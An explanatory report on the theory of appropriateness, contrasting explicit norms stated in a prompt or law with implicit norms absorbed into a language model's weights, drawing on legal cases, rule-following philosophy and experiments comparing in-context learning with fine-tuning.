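# Explicit and implicit norms in language models: rules stated in a prompt and standards absorbed in training

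## What is the difference between an explicit and an implicit norm?

A norm is a standard of behaviour that a community upholds by approving of some conduct and disapproving of other conduct. An explicit norm has an exact wording that people can look up or recite, while an implicit norm has none, although people follow it and notice at once when somebody does not. Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have built a theory of social behaviour around this difference, and they explain it by comparing people to language models, the programs behind today's chatbots.

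The law against theft is a norm with an exact wording. In the first section of the *Theft Act 1968*, the British Parliament defined a thief as someone who "dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another" and intends to deprive the owner of it permanently. Five further sections explain how to interpret the definition. Two people who disagree about whether a bicycle was stolen or borrowed can therefore refer to the same text.

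People who disagree about how close to stand in conversation have no written rule to consult. The anthropologist Edward Hall sorted everyday distances into four zones (intimate, personal, social and public), with the intimate zone ending at about half a metre, but these are an observer's categories. According to a 2024 pilot study, *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot*, people settle into a distance without thinking about it or calculating it, and they find it unpleasant when somebody forces them closer.

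People give very different figures when asked how close someone can come before they feel uncomfortable. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* (2021) reports answers from 614 people in Croatia, collected before the COVID-19 pandemic, who marked this distance on a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. The average was 109 centimetres for a stranger, 90 for an acquaintance and 76 for someone close. The standard deviation for strangers was 29 centimetres, so 80 and 135 were both fairly ordinary answers.

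### Conventions, sanctions and norms

This report takes its distinction between explicit and implicit norms from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They define a norm in terms of convention and sanction, and use both words a little differently from everyday English.

Leibo and colleagues take the term *convention* from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Reproducing is looser than copying, requiring only that the later pattern would have been different if the earlier one had been different in some respect. For example, English speakers say "hello" when they pick up the phone. Any other word would work as well, and if everyone else switched to another word, each remaining speaker would have a reason to switch too. Leibo and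 colleagues' test for sensitivity to convention is to rewrite a simulated person's memories so that everybody in them says "duck duck duck" as a greeting. A person who is sensitive to convention will start saying it, and the new greeting becomes more probable as a larger share of the memories is rewritten.

The parties to a convention need not all do the same thing. Manufacturers cut bolts to fit the nuts already in circulation, and the thread size persists even though nuts and bolts are different objects. The definition excludes behaviour that people repeat because it works better than the alternatives. A carpenter who picks up a stronger joint from another carpenter has learned a skill rather than a convention.

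Conventions differ in *scope*, the set of people who reproduce them. Leibo (2025), in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at MIT, gives the example of a narrow convention, a pet name that works between two partners though nobody else knows it. One of the paper's authors grew up in a family that expected everyone to wash their hands on coming home, which is also a narrow convention. More or less a whole society, including strangers, takes part in a generic convention, such as the general disapproval of littering in parks.

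A *sanction* is any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, such as praise, a frown, a blast on a car horn or a prison sentence. The target does not have to notice it. If someone tells a friend that the president behaved appallingly, the president is unaffected, but the friend learns more about what people expect of presidents. Which acts convey disapproval depends on convention, so an outsider can miss them. When the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada, she misunderstood her hosts' repeated warnings about displaying emotion in public, and they had to take increasingly strong measures before she understood.

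Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour *normative* when a generically conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. The behaviour itself does not have to be conventional. Skilful woodworking, for example, is normative because people praise it, but it is not a convention, because carpenters use good technique partly to keep their tables from wobbling. Thread sizes are a convention but not a norm, and driving on the correct side of the road is both.

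In a study cited by Leibo and colleagues, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told members of the Turkana, a herding people in northwest Kenya, stories about a warrior who had failed his companions in combat. They asked whether people would criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or refuse to let their daughter marry him. People endorsed these sanctions more often for a coward, who had broken a norm, than for an unskilled warrior, who had not, even though the lack of skill may have harmed the raiding party just as much.

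Because the sanctioning must be generic, the definition excludes the habits of families and friends. Friends who take turns paying for dinner expect this of each other, and one may resent it when the other forgets, but under this definition they have no norm. Leibo says this was a choice about words. His group wanted to use "norm" for the impersonal standards that hold between strangers, and they treat close relationships separately.

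### The test of exact wording

A norm is explicit if its community can state it exactly, in standard wording that all its members share and use to decide whether someone has complied. Otherwise, it is implicit. The community is the group of people who reproduce the pattern of sanctioning.

A norm is explicit only if people share a wording of it, and being able to state some rule is not enough. Leibo and colleagues imagine a person who says that one should stand a third of a metre from friends when talking. Someone else will name a different figure, and a third person will hold out an arm instead of giving a number. All of them would back away from a stranger who talked to them from ten centimetres, so they agree on the case but have no common statement of the rule. Measuring the average distance, which is 109 centimetres for Croatians, does not make the norm explicit, because Croatians do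 not consult that figure when they decide that someone is standing too close.

Tipping in restaurants is another of their examples. In a tipping culture, everyone knows that leaving nothing is unacceptable, but the right amount depends on the kind of restaurant, the service and the place. Diners can tell a stingy tip from a decent one but would struggle to write down the standard. Tipping is a less clear example than distance because people do quote percentages, but these vary from person to person and don't settle whether a particular tip was stingy.

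The best-known example comes from the United States Supreme Court. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the justices had to decide whether Ohio could convict a man for showing the film *The Lovers*. Justice Potter Stewart thought that the Constitution allowed criminal punishment only for hard-core pornography. He declined to define the term and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly, but he wrote "I know it when I see it" and said that this film was not hard-core pornography.

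Stewart's remark illustrates judgment without a rule, but it is a weaker example of the agreement on cases that an implicit norm also needs. Three of the nine justices would have let the conviction stand, and one of them, Chief Justice Earl Warren, doubted that any national standard of obscenity existed. If he was right, people may have agreed well enough within one town but not with people in the next, which would make obscenity a collection of local implicit norms rather than a single national one. Leibo and colleagues also count as implicit what psychologists call moral dumbfounding, in which people keep to a moral verdict after they have run out of reasons for it.

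A single act can fall under both an explicit and an implicit norm. Suppose a man snatches a woman's purse in the street. A court convicts him by applying the law to the facts before it. A bystander who shouts, gives chase or calls the police has probably never read the definition of theft and does not need to. The court condemns the act under an explicit norm and the bystander under an implicit one. The test therefore classifies patterns of sanctioning and should not be used to classify behaviours.

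### Why an ambiguous law is still explicit

Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit when the community has one precise formulation of it, in language that all its members use. Statutes can therefore be explicit even though they are full of words whose application is uncertain, and lawyers can spend years disputing what they require.

The word "dishonestly" in the definition of theft shows how this works. The UK Supreme Court considered its meaning in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). Mr Ivey, a professional gambler, had won £7.7 million in two days at punto banco, a card game that normally involves no skill. His associate pretended to be superstitious and asked the croupier to turn certain cards around, which let him recognise the valuable ones by tiny irregularities along their edges. The casino refused to pay, and he sued. The court held unanimously that he had cheated, and it set out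 a single test for dishonesty in criminal and civil cases. A court or jury must first establish what the person actually knew or believed, and then ask whether the conduct was honest by the "standards of ordinary decent people". Since 1982, criminal juries had also had to ask whether the defendant must have realised that ordinary people would call the conduct dishonest. The court abolished this requirement because it favoured defendants whose own standards were furthest from everyone else's.

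They did not list dishonest acts, and they said it would be unwise to attempt a definition of cheating at gambling. Jurors have to recognise dishonesty without a definition, much as Stewart recognised pornography. An explicit norm can thus contain an implicit one. The law of theft still passes the test for an explicit norm, because everyone who disputes a case is arguing about the same sentence and can reason from it to situations that Parliament never considered. Warren similarly observed in *Jacobellis* that lawyers had used the term "negligence" for centuries and could define it only in the most general way, yet the courts had managed to apply it.

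### Laws and proverbs

Explicit norms include some informal rules as well as laws. Leibo and colleagues use the word *proverb* for any informal rule with a familiar wording, such as "better late than never" or "don't wear white after Labor Day". Proverbs count as explicit because people can quote them word for word, cite them as a reason for disapproving of someone, and draw conclusions from them. But no court decides whether someone has violated a proverb, and applying one to a particular case usually requires an analogy.

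They are also poor guides, a weakness that Leibo and colleagues call the "poverty of proverbs". A proverb survives by word of mouth, so it has to be short enough to learn, remember and pass on easily. A short rule carries little information, so it fits the few cases that come readily to mind and fails in less typical ones. Leibo and colleagues' examples include "an eye for an eye" and "do unto others as you would have them do unto you". A person whose neighbour has wronged him could follow either saying, but the two lead to roughly opposite actions, and neither specifies when it applies.

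A law can be as long as its subject needs because it can survive without everybody remembering it. Legislators write it down, often in technical language meant to reduce conflicting readings, and there are procedures for deciding doubtful cases and amending the text. Writing helps but is not essential. Medieval Icelanders elected a law speaker who memorised the entire law and recited it, and who alone could declare with finality what it contained. A proverb may also have a fixed wording, but nobody has the authority to rule on it.

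In simulations of simple abstract games, however, Santos and colleagues in 2018 and Yaman and colleagues in 2023 found that simpler norms did more to promote cooperation. Leibo and colleagues reply that these environments were too simple for the results to be very informative. They cite field research on fisheries, forests, groundwater and city parking, where rules that work tend to contain a lot of information about the resource. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, since a game with very few moves leaves little for a detailed rule to specify. They do see a use for proverbs, which give people discussing values a shared starting point because everyone knows them.

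### Context and weights

A *language model* is a program that predicts text. Given a stretch of writing, it computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called *weights*, which developers set by training the model. In the first and longest phase, *pre-training*, they run the program over an enormous collection of human writing. Each time its prediction of the next word is off, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. By the end, the weights reflect a great deal about grammar, facts and how people usually behave, though none of it is stored as sentences.

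A *prompt* is the text that somebody gives to the trained model. The *context* is all the text the model uses to produce its answer, including the prompt, the conversation so far and any stored notes that the surrounding software adds. Changing the context changes the answer but not the model's weights. If a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word on its own, a capable model will supply the French, though nobody stated the task. This is called *in-context learning*. Leibo and colleagues compare the context to "temporary programming", since the effect is gone in a new conversation without the examples. The effects of *fine-tuning* last longer. Developers train an already trained model further on chosen material, such as several thousand courteous replies to customers. This changes the weights, and afterwards the model tends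 to write courteously even if the prompt doesn't tell it to.

The theory's central claim is that explicit norms work through the context, where a rule can be written as a sentence, while implicit norms work through the weights, which have absorbed a standard from many examples of it.

Leibo and colleagues proposed this in December 2024. They mean it to apply to people as well as to chatbots, since they model a person as someone with a language model in the head. Leibo told an MIT audience in March 2025 that this was a computational model whose predictions can be checked against data, not a claim about what human beings deep down are. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, March 2026), a later paper in the series, restates the definitions more briefly and concentrates on human behaviour. According to *A Guide to the Theory of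 Appropriateness Papers*, an online index to the series, each paper can be read without the others, but one phrase in the 2026 abstract can mislead a reader who starts there. The abstract associates implicit norms with "long-term memory", meaning what experience has built into the weights. The theory also gives each person a separate stock of remembered sentences, which is where newly learned explicit norms belong.

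## How does each kind of norm act on behaviour?

Leibo and colleagues model a person as a system with three parts. The *pattern-completion network* (*p*) is a trained language model, and the *memory store* (*M*) is a set of remembered sentences. The *workspace* is a temporary text that the person assembles whenever something happens, and the network continues this text to produce the next action. An explicit norm has to enter the workspace before it can affect behaviour, while an implicit norm is already in the network's weights.

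In this model, a decision is a prediction. Leibo's group borrow from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a kind of performance, and imagine an actor playing a woman called Alice. The actor predicts what Alice would do next, and Alice does it. She does not then check the prediction against her own wishes, because they were already part of the text that the actor continued.

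### From observation to action

Everything in the model is text, including what people see and what they do. At time $t$ a person receives an observation, $o_t$, which becomes the first line of a new workspace. The person then adds further pieces of text, one at a time. These pieces, which the theory calls *assemblies*, may be memories, thoughts, goals or plans. After $k$ additions the workspace is

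$$\mathbf{z}_t^{(k)} = (o_t, z_t^{(1)}, \dots, z_t^{(k)})$$

where the bold $\mathbf{z}$ stands for the whole workspace and each plain $z$ for one added piece.

One way to add a piece is to retrieve it from memory:

$$q = \phi^Q(\mathbf{z}_t^{(k-1)}) \qquad\text{and then}\qquad z_t^{(k)} = \operatorname{argmax}_{m \in M_t} S(m, q)$$

$M_t$ is the memory store at time $t$, and $m$ is a memory in it. The function $\phi^Q$ turns the workspace so far into a search query, $q$, such as "Alice in Rome in 2024". $S$ scores how similar each memory is to the query, and "argmax" picks the memory with the highest score. $S$ could compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

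The other way is to put a question to the network:

$$z_t^{(k)} \sim p\left(\cdot \mid \phi_k^Z(\mathbf{z}_t^{(k-1)})\right)$$

The function $\phi_k^Z$ turns the workspace into a prompt, usually by adding a question such as "How is Alice feeling?". The expression $p(\cdot \mid \dots)$ is the probability the network gives to each possible continuation of that prompt, and $\sim$ means that the model draws one continuation at random according to those probabilities. If the answer is "Alice is hungry", that sentence joins the workspace and affects everything after it.

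Once the workspace has all $K$ of its added pieces, the person acts:

$$a_t \sim p\left(\cdot \mid \phi^{\pi}(\mathbf{z}_t^{(K)})\right)$$

This is the same operation with a different question. The function $\phi^{\pi}$ adds something like "What does Alice do next?", and the answer is the action, $a_t$. Finally, the person remembers the episode:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{\phi^M(\mathbf{z}_t)\}$$

The completed workspace, $\mathbf{z}_t$, includes the action. The function $\phi^M$ turns the workspace into a single piece of text, and $\cup$ adds this text to the store, so tomorrow Alice can recall what she saw, thought and did today.

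The formula for the action contains *p* but not *M*. Leibo and colleagues describe memories as "locked away" until a retrieval step brings them into the workspace. Someone who has learned a rule but doesn't think of it at the right moment therefore behaves as if she had never learned it, unless long practice has built the rule into her weights. She doesn't have to recall an implicit norm, because the network that holds it takes part in every action.

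The theory assumes that people store rules and recall them when they are relevant, because repeating a rule all day would leave little room in working memory for anything else. In the 2024 version, recalled memories come first in the workspace, current perceptions second and the action last. An explicit norm near the beginning of the text influences the action at the end, much as the opening of a sentence limits how it can finish.

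### The appropriateness logic

The formulas leave open which questions a person puts to the network. The theory calls a sequence of such questions a *decision logic*, and the one it mainly relies on comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen:

1. What kind of situation is this?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. What does someone like me do in a situation like this?

The network answers the first question by summarising what the person has just observed and the second by summarising her memories. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, someone who remembers listening happily to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music many times, and to electronic dance music only rarely, concludes that she is the kind of person who prefers the folk music. Both answers go into the workspace, and the answer to the third question is the action.

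Implicit norms affect behaviour mostly at the third question. Suppose Alice is at the funeral of a colleague she hardly knew. Her first two answers might be "This is a funeral" and "Alice worked with the man who died". Neither is a rule about how to behave, and she may not recall one. The network will still very probably continue with Alice speaking quietly and leaving the front seats to the family, because that is how colleagues behave at funerals in its training text. If she does remember a rule about funerals, it joins the two answers in the workspace, and the network continues from all three.

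Leibo and colleagues offer this list of questions as a description of how people combine information, without claiming that people silently recite it, and they allow for other lists. Someone who asks what her options are, what would follow from each and which has the highest expected value is reasoning like the rational chooser in an economics textbook. People can choose a list explicitly, as when a manager remembers an instruction to compare costs and benefits, or out of absorbed habit. In this theory, deliberating means asking more questions before acting.

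### Alice, the apple and the banana

In the theory's main worked example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. Retrieval adds two memories to her workspace, that she is hungry and that she likes to eat apples. The network then predicts what Alice does next, and the likely prediction is that she eats the apple.

Anyone who builds the model has to choose how to word the question put to the network, and the wording may make Alice more or less obedient before any norm has entered her workspace. The question in the 2026 paper is what Alice *does* next, but the corresponding question in the 2024 paper is what she *should* do. A network trained on human writing could easily answer these differently, because people use "should" to ask for advice, while a forecast of what somebody will do has to allow for bad behaviour.

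Suppose her memory store also contains a request from a few minutes ago, in which her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him. If she retrieves the request, she will probably eat the banana. Bob's request is not a norm, because it concerns only the two of them and a single apple, but it affects her in the same way an explicit norm would, as a sentence in the workspace that influences the network's output.

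Replacing Bob's request with the memory "It is forbidden to eat apples" also makes Alice less likely to eat the apple. Leibo and colleagues expect the memory to have a stronger effect than the request, and to come to mind in many situations involving apples, whereas the request matters only in this one. They do not report a test of these expectations.

The stronger effect would have to come from the weights. Nothing in the workspace specifies how much a prohibition should count against hunger or a favour to a friend, so this has to come from what the network learned in training about how people respond to each. The difference in scope is less well supported, because a memory about Bob and an apple may well resemble next week's query about an apple, and the retrieval formula has no separate term for a memory's age. If the old request were retrieved again, the network would have to infer that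 it had lapsed.

The last change replaces the banana with a plate. Alice does not need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network has learned in training what plates are for and is very unlikely to suggest eating one. It would probably need an explicit memory, such as "this plate is edible", to do so. If the apple were forbidden and only the plate were left, Alice would presumably eat nothing.

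The plate is a good example of implicit knowledge, but it doesn't illustrate an implicit norm well, because people avoid eating plates to avoid injury and would do so even if nobody disapproved. A closer example is a half-eaten apple that a stranger has left on the next table while he takes a phone call. Alice will almost certainly leave it alone, even if she remembers no rule about strangers' leftovers, and other people would be appalled if she took it. In the model, the same mechanism stops her from eating the plate and from taking the apple.

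Text in the workspace can also come from the network itself. If the model first generates the question of how long it is until Alice's next meal, the answer might be that she has a feast in an hour, which makes her more likely to eat nothing. The sentence about the feast affects her decision in the same way as a remembered request or rule, even though nobody told her to wait.

### How much of the effect comes from the rule?

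The theory's definition of sensitivity to a sanction requires only that adding a memory of disapproval make an action less probable, by any amount. The measure below is an illustration and not part of the theory, but it helps separate the effect of a written rule from the tendencies the model already had.

The *odds* of an action are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose a researcher runs the apple-and-banana scene 1,000 times without the prohibition, and Alice eats the apple in 900 of them. The odds are 900 to 100, or 9. The researcher then adds the sentence "It is forbidden to eat apples" and runs the scene another 1,000 times. Alice now eats the apple in only 100 runs, so the odds are 100 to 900, or 1/9. The rule has divided the odds by 81:

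$$\text{odds with the rule} = \text{odds without the rule} \times \text{effect of the rule} = 9 \times \tfrac{1}{81} = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

The odds that a network does something when the prompt doesn't prohibit it reflect the implicit norms it absorbed in training. The factor by which adding a prohibition changes those odds reflects the effect of the explicit rule.

The same rule can leave very different probabilities, depending on how likely the behaviour was without it. If Alice would eat the apple half the time without the rule, dividing her odds by 81 lowers that to about 1%. If she would eat it 99% of the time, the same division lowers that only to 55%, so she still breaks the rule more often than not. Measured in percentage points, the rule would look weaker in both of these cases than in the original one, although it divides the odds by 81 in all three. The plate is an extreme case. If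 eating it came up once in a million runs of the network, the memory that this plate is edible would have to multiply the odds by about a million to make eating it as likely as not.

The separation is imperfect because some of the starting odds also come from explicit text, such as the sentence already in Alice's workspace that she likes apples. A researcher would have to hold the rest of the workspace fixed and treat the starting odds as the effect of everything except the rule under study. To isolate the effect of the weights, the researcher would also have to remove the other memories.

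The factor of 81 also depends on the network. The same six words might divide the odds by 5 or by 5,000 in a network with different weights. The measured effect of the explicit part is therefore a joint effect of the sentence and the weights.

### Can a written rule work alone?

Someone playing a new card game is about as close as anyone gets to being guided by explicit norms alone. Leibo and colleagues point out that a person who has just heard the rules for the first time can't have built up any habits for this game. She may fall back on what she knows about similar games, but this won't help if the new one is different enough. At the start she has little reason to play one card over another, and the rules guide nearly everything she does. Even so, she has to know what people mean by a "turn" or a "hand", and she probably knows without being told that she shouldn't peek at other players'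 cards.

Philosophers have argued that every written rule depends on something unwritten in this way. For example, Alice has to decide whether the prohibition on apples covers apple juice. Somebody could add a second rule that anything made from apples counts as an apple, but then she would have to decide whether that includes a cake with a spoonful of apple purée. A third rule could settle this, but she would have to apply its words too. If she always needed another rule before she could apply the one she had, she could never apply the first.

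In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described the problem as a paradox in which "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because people can interpret a rule so that any action agrees with it. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in particular cases.

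The philosopher Saul Kripke later gave the problem an arithmetical form, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies to language models. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked to add 68 and 57, and answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she may always have meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both operations, so nothing in her past usage makes 125 the right answer, and the same problem arises for any other expression. In the paper's version of the argument, the conclusion is that a model based only on a finite stock of past uses cannot capture what words mean.

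In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom drew a conclusion about norms from Wittgenstein's paradox. McCullagh (2002), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, breaks the reasoning into steps. Suppose that what makes an action correct is always that it applies a rule. People can apply a rule wrongly, so the action must apply the rule correctly. But applying a rule is itself an action, so there must be a second rule that makes the application correct. People can apply the second rule wrongly as well, which calls for a third, and so on without end.

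Brandom's solution was to drop the assumption that all correctness comes from stated rules. He argued that explicit rules presuppose "norms implicit in practices", so some of what people do must be right or wrong even when no one has stated what makes it so.

### Where the model stops the regress

In the theory's model, a rule for interpreting the prohibition on apples adds another sentence to the workspace, and a rule for interpreting that rule adds another. This regress ends at the formula for the action. However many sentences the workspace contains, a calculation with the weights of *p* turns the whole text into an action, without a further sentence explaining how.

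A written rule also relies on unwritten knowledge to be recalled at the right time, as well as to have the right effect. Alice recalls the rule about apples because $S$ gives it a high score for similarity to her situation, not because she consults another rule about when to recall it. If $S$ compared only the spelling of words, she might fail to recall the prohibition when somebody offered her a Granny Smith. A good measure of similarity therefore has to draw on unwritten knowledge of what the words mean.

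This also suggests a partial reply to the problem of "quus". Finite training leaves a network with one particular set of weights, which makes some continuations far more probable than others, though it does not logically exclude strange ones. Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a culture and a language have much the same network, at least for ordinary situations. If so, they will mostly apply a new rule in the same way without discussing it. The reply is partial because it explains why people agree on 125 but not what makes 125 correct, which is what Kripke's sceptic wanted to know. The sceptic was also asking about a human being, so his argument gives no reason to think that networks are worse off than people.

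The weights explain why Alice puts down the apple juice, but not why she is right to do so, since a badly trained network would also turn the rule into some action. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that a machine can produce sequences that fit the rule of addition without following it, because following it means taking part in a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. By this standard, an isolated language model might conform perfectly to an implicit norm without following it.

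The theory can answer this because it defines a norm by a community's approval and disapproval, not by what is in anyone's weights. Alice is right about the juice if the people who share the rule would object to her drinking it. Her weights hold her understanding of the norm, but the community's responses set the standard she can meet or fail to meet.

Brandom also relied on social practices. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that his account fails in both its aims, which were to escape the regress of rules and to distinguish a norm from mere regular behaviour. Salis (2019), in *Implicit norms*, defends him, partly by arguing that a correct understanding of sanctions can meet both demands. Hattiangadi's objection is also a difficulty for Leibo's group, because disapproval is behaviour too. If people regularly frown at anyone who drinks apple juice, their frowning is one more regularity, and somebody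 can ask what makes it correct.

Under the theory's definitions, people keep up a pattern of disapproval because of precedent, and the pattern needs no further justification. That is enough for a theory meant to explain behaviour, but it makes it hard to see how a whole community could misapply its own rule. Lawyers believe this can happen, and the UK Supreme Court's ruling on dishonesty is an example. The theory could perhaps reply that the community's pattern of approval includes deference to the Supreme Court, so the judges were using the authority of one part of the pattern to correct another.

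### Doubts about the regress

McCullagh thinks the regress argument proves less than Brandom thought. His first objection is that practices lead to a regress just as rules do. Consider the practice of crossing oneself on entering a church. A visitor can do this wrongly, so her action is correct only if she takes part in the practice correctly. This seems to call for a second practice, in which people judge how others cross themselves. But they can judge badly, so the second practice calls for a third. If the argument shows that rules can't be the foundation of correctness, it shows the same about practices.

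McCullagh also objects to a premise that both regresses need, which is that whenever someone can apply a rule correctly, she could also have applied it incorrectly in the same situation. People often do misapply rules, but this shows only that some situations allow it. Simple arithmetic seems to produce no disputes. McCullagh argues that Wittgenstein himself rejected the premise, and cites his remarks on the number after 449. Wittgenstein treated it as a stipulation that only someone who arrives at 450 has carried out the operation "+1", so a person who writes 454 has not added one at all. In such a case, applying the rule is the same as applying it correctly, so no second rule is needed.

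This also affects how one reads Wittgenstein's remark that obeying a rule is a practice. Brandom took practices to be more basic than rules. McCullagh points out that the remark does not describe obeying a rule as *resting on* a practice. In his view, Wittgenstein used the word "practice" to remind readers of features that rules already have, not to propose a theory of what underlies them.

McCullagh needs only one exception to refute a premise about every rule and every situation, and the example from arithmetic is a plausible one. The example is less helpful for social rules. A juror who misjudges whether a defendant was dishonest has still applied the law of theft, but wrongly. Alice could make an honest mistake about the cake. In cases like these, a person can apply a rule incorrectly, and adding more written rules does not remove that possibility.

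The model does not depend on who is right about this, because it rests only on the causal claim that a sentence has no effect on behaviour until something turns it into an action. In the model, the weights do that. This leaves open whether every explicit norm rests on a further layer of implicit norms. Much of what the network contributes is grammar or plain fact, such as what an apple is. If McCullagh is right, knowing that a bite counts as eating is part of following the rule about apples, and Alice does not need a second, unwritten norm to know it.

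## How is each kind of norm acquired, and does it generalise differently?

People can learn an explicit norm by hearing it once, but they usually need many consistent cases to absorb an implicit one. Similarly, a rule in a language model's prompt takes effect at once, while training changes the model's weights in small steps over many examples. Experiments also show that models generalise what they learn in training differently from what they are given in a prompt.

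### One telling or many cases

A chatbot can follow a new rule as soon as a developer adds it to the prompt, just as a card player who is told that a seven reverses the direction of play can apply that rule on the next turn.

A model can follow a written rule after reading it once because extensive training on other instructions has already shaped its weights. According to *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), models fresh from pre-training, such as GPT-3, could pick up a task from a few examples but could not follow arbitrary instructions. Developers solved this with *instruction tuning*, in which they fine-tuned models on many pairs of an instruction and a good response, from tasks as different as translation and arithmetic. The tuned models could follow instructions for tasks they had never seen.

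A community has no agreed wording for an implicit norm, so nobody can pass it on by stating it. Leibo and colleagues propose that the weights acquire such patterns through repeated exposure to consistent examples. They also conjecture that newcomers adopt a community's norms by observing whom people sanction and for what. If a pattern has rare exceptions or varies a lot with context, they expect people to keep relying on specific remembered examples. For example, someone who tips out of habit may still have to remember the one café whose owner takes offence.

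Learning a norm does not always require repetition. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues briefly showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a new game, and many of the children protested when a puppet then played it differently. A child who already knows what a game is can apparently learn from very few examples that there is a right way to play a new one.

### Reber's artificial grammars

Arthur Reber's *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967) is the classic evidence that people pick up patterns nobody has told them about. Reber, a psychologist, wrote a small set of rules for which letters could follow which, and used them to generate strings of consonants. Volunteers who memorised some of these strings, in what they thought was a memory test, improved faster than volunteers who memorised random strings of the same letters. In a second experiment, Reber waited until people had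 memorised the strings before telling them that the strings followed rules. He then asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They got about 79% right, compared with 50% for guessing, but could say little about what the rules were.

Psychologists still disagree about how unconscious this knowledge is. In 1984, Don Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable, and found that these marks could account for how well people sorted the strings. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau showed in 1990 that people who had studied only pairs of letters did nearly as well as those who had studied whole strings. On this evidence, Reber's volunteers had learned many small facts, such as which pairs were common, and could report them if asked the right question.

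Other experiments suggest that people do not put all of this knowledge into words. Robert Mathews and colleagues (1989) had people write instructions for a partner who had never seen the strings. The partners did better than chance but worse than the writers. Zoltán Dienes and colleagues later found that people could do better than chance even when they believed they were guessing.

The theory of appropriateness does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because people can be conscious of much of what they have learned and still have no shared wording for it. Volunteers who relied on different letter pairs mostly agreed about which strings were acceptable, just as people who name different distances as too close may all back away from the same stranger. Nobody in the experiments disapproved of an ungrammatical string, so the results show how people could absorb the regularity in an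 implicit norm, but not how they learn that others will enforce it.

### How training leaves norms in the weights

Human writing records both what people do and how others react. A novel describes a guest who arrives two hours late and a host who is cold to him all evening, and an advice column explains how to apologise. To predict such text well, a model has to predict both the conduct and the disapproval.

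A simple calculation shows why the examples have to be consistent. Suppose that in the training text, nine out of ten late guests apologise, and let $q$ be the probability the model gives to an apology. Training reduces the average *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next:

$$L(q) = -0.9 \log q - 0.1 \log (1-q)$$

The slope of this function is $-0.9/q + 0.1/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = 0.9$, so the model does best by matching the proportion in the text. If only half the guests apologised, $q$ would settle at 0.5, and the model would have no tendency either way unless something else in the text distinguished the two groups. Repetition matters because each example usually moves the weights only a little.

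In fine-tuning, developers choose how often a behaviour appears in the training examples. If every example reply begins with an apology, the probability that the model apologises in similar conversations rises towards one. Developers can also fine-tune a model on a written rule, but they more often use examples.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate a model's answers, and an automatic procedure then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. The raters don't have to state the standard they are applying. Their judgments are closer to sanctions than anything in pre-training is, because they respond to this particular model's own answers.

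### Learning a grammar in a prompt and in training

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models a task much like Reber's. They generated strings from artificial grammars and either fine-tuned a model on them or put them in its prompt, with no instructions in either case. They checked whether the model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

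Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 when trained on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, scores depended heavily on the model, and model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Most models also did better with fine-tuning than with prompting when both methods used the same number of strings. When Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules before the test, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only on the grammar closest to the original.

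The prompts in this experiment contained cases but no rule. This matters because the theory pairs rules with the context and cases with the weights, although a prompt can also contain cases and training data can also contain rules. For a norm taught by cases, the results favour training if future situations will resemble the examples, but give little reason to expect either method to work if the community's practice has changed much. The models had no instruction tuning and were small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters.

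### Rules and resemblance

A learner who has seen only some cases can extend them to a new one in at least two ways. Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar town has seen three greetings:

| Person greeted | Place | Greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Elder | Indoors | Bow |
| Elder | Outdoors | Bow |
| Peer | Outdoors | Nod |
| Peer | Indoors | ? |

The simplest rule that fits the remembered cases is to bow to elders and nod to peers, so the visitor should nod. If she judged only by resemblance to those cases, she would bow about half the time, because the new case happens in the same place as one of the bows but involves a peer, as the nod did.

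Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used this design with abstract patterns in place of greetings. They trained small transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models, from scratch. When a network learned the three cases in training, it followed the simple rule on the fourth. When the cases appeared only in its context, it split its answers evenly between the two labels, as a learner relying on resemblance would.

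Chan and colleagues gave a language model with 70 billion weights a prompt containing cases made up of colours, shapes and nonsense labels. Unlike the small networks, it followed the rule more often than resemblance alone could explain. This tendency was weaker in a model with 7 billion weights and almost absent in one with 1 billion. The small networks also learned to follow rules from context after training on sequences that required it. Natural language may provide similar training, because much of it has a rule-like structure.

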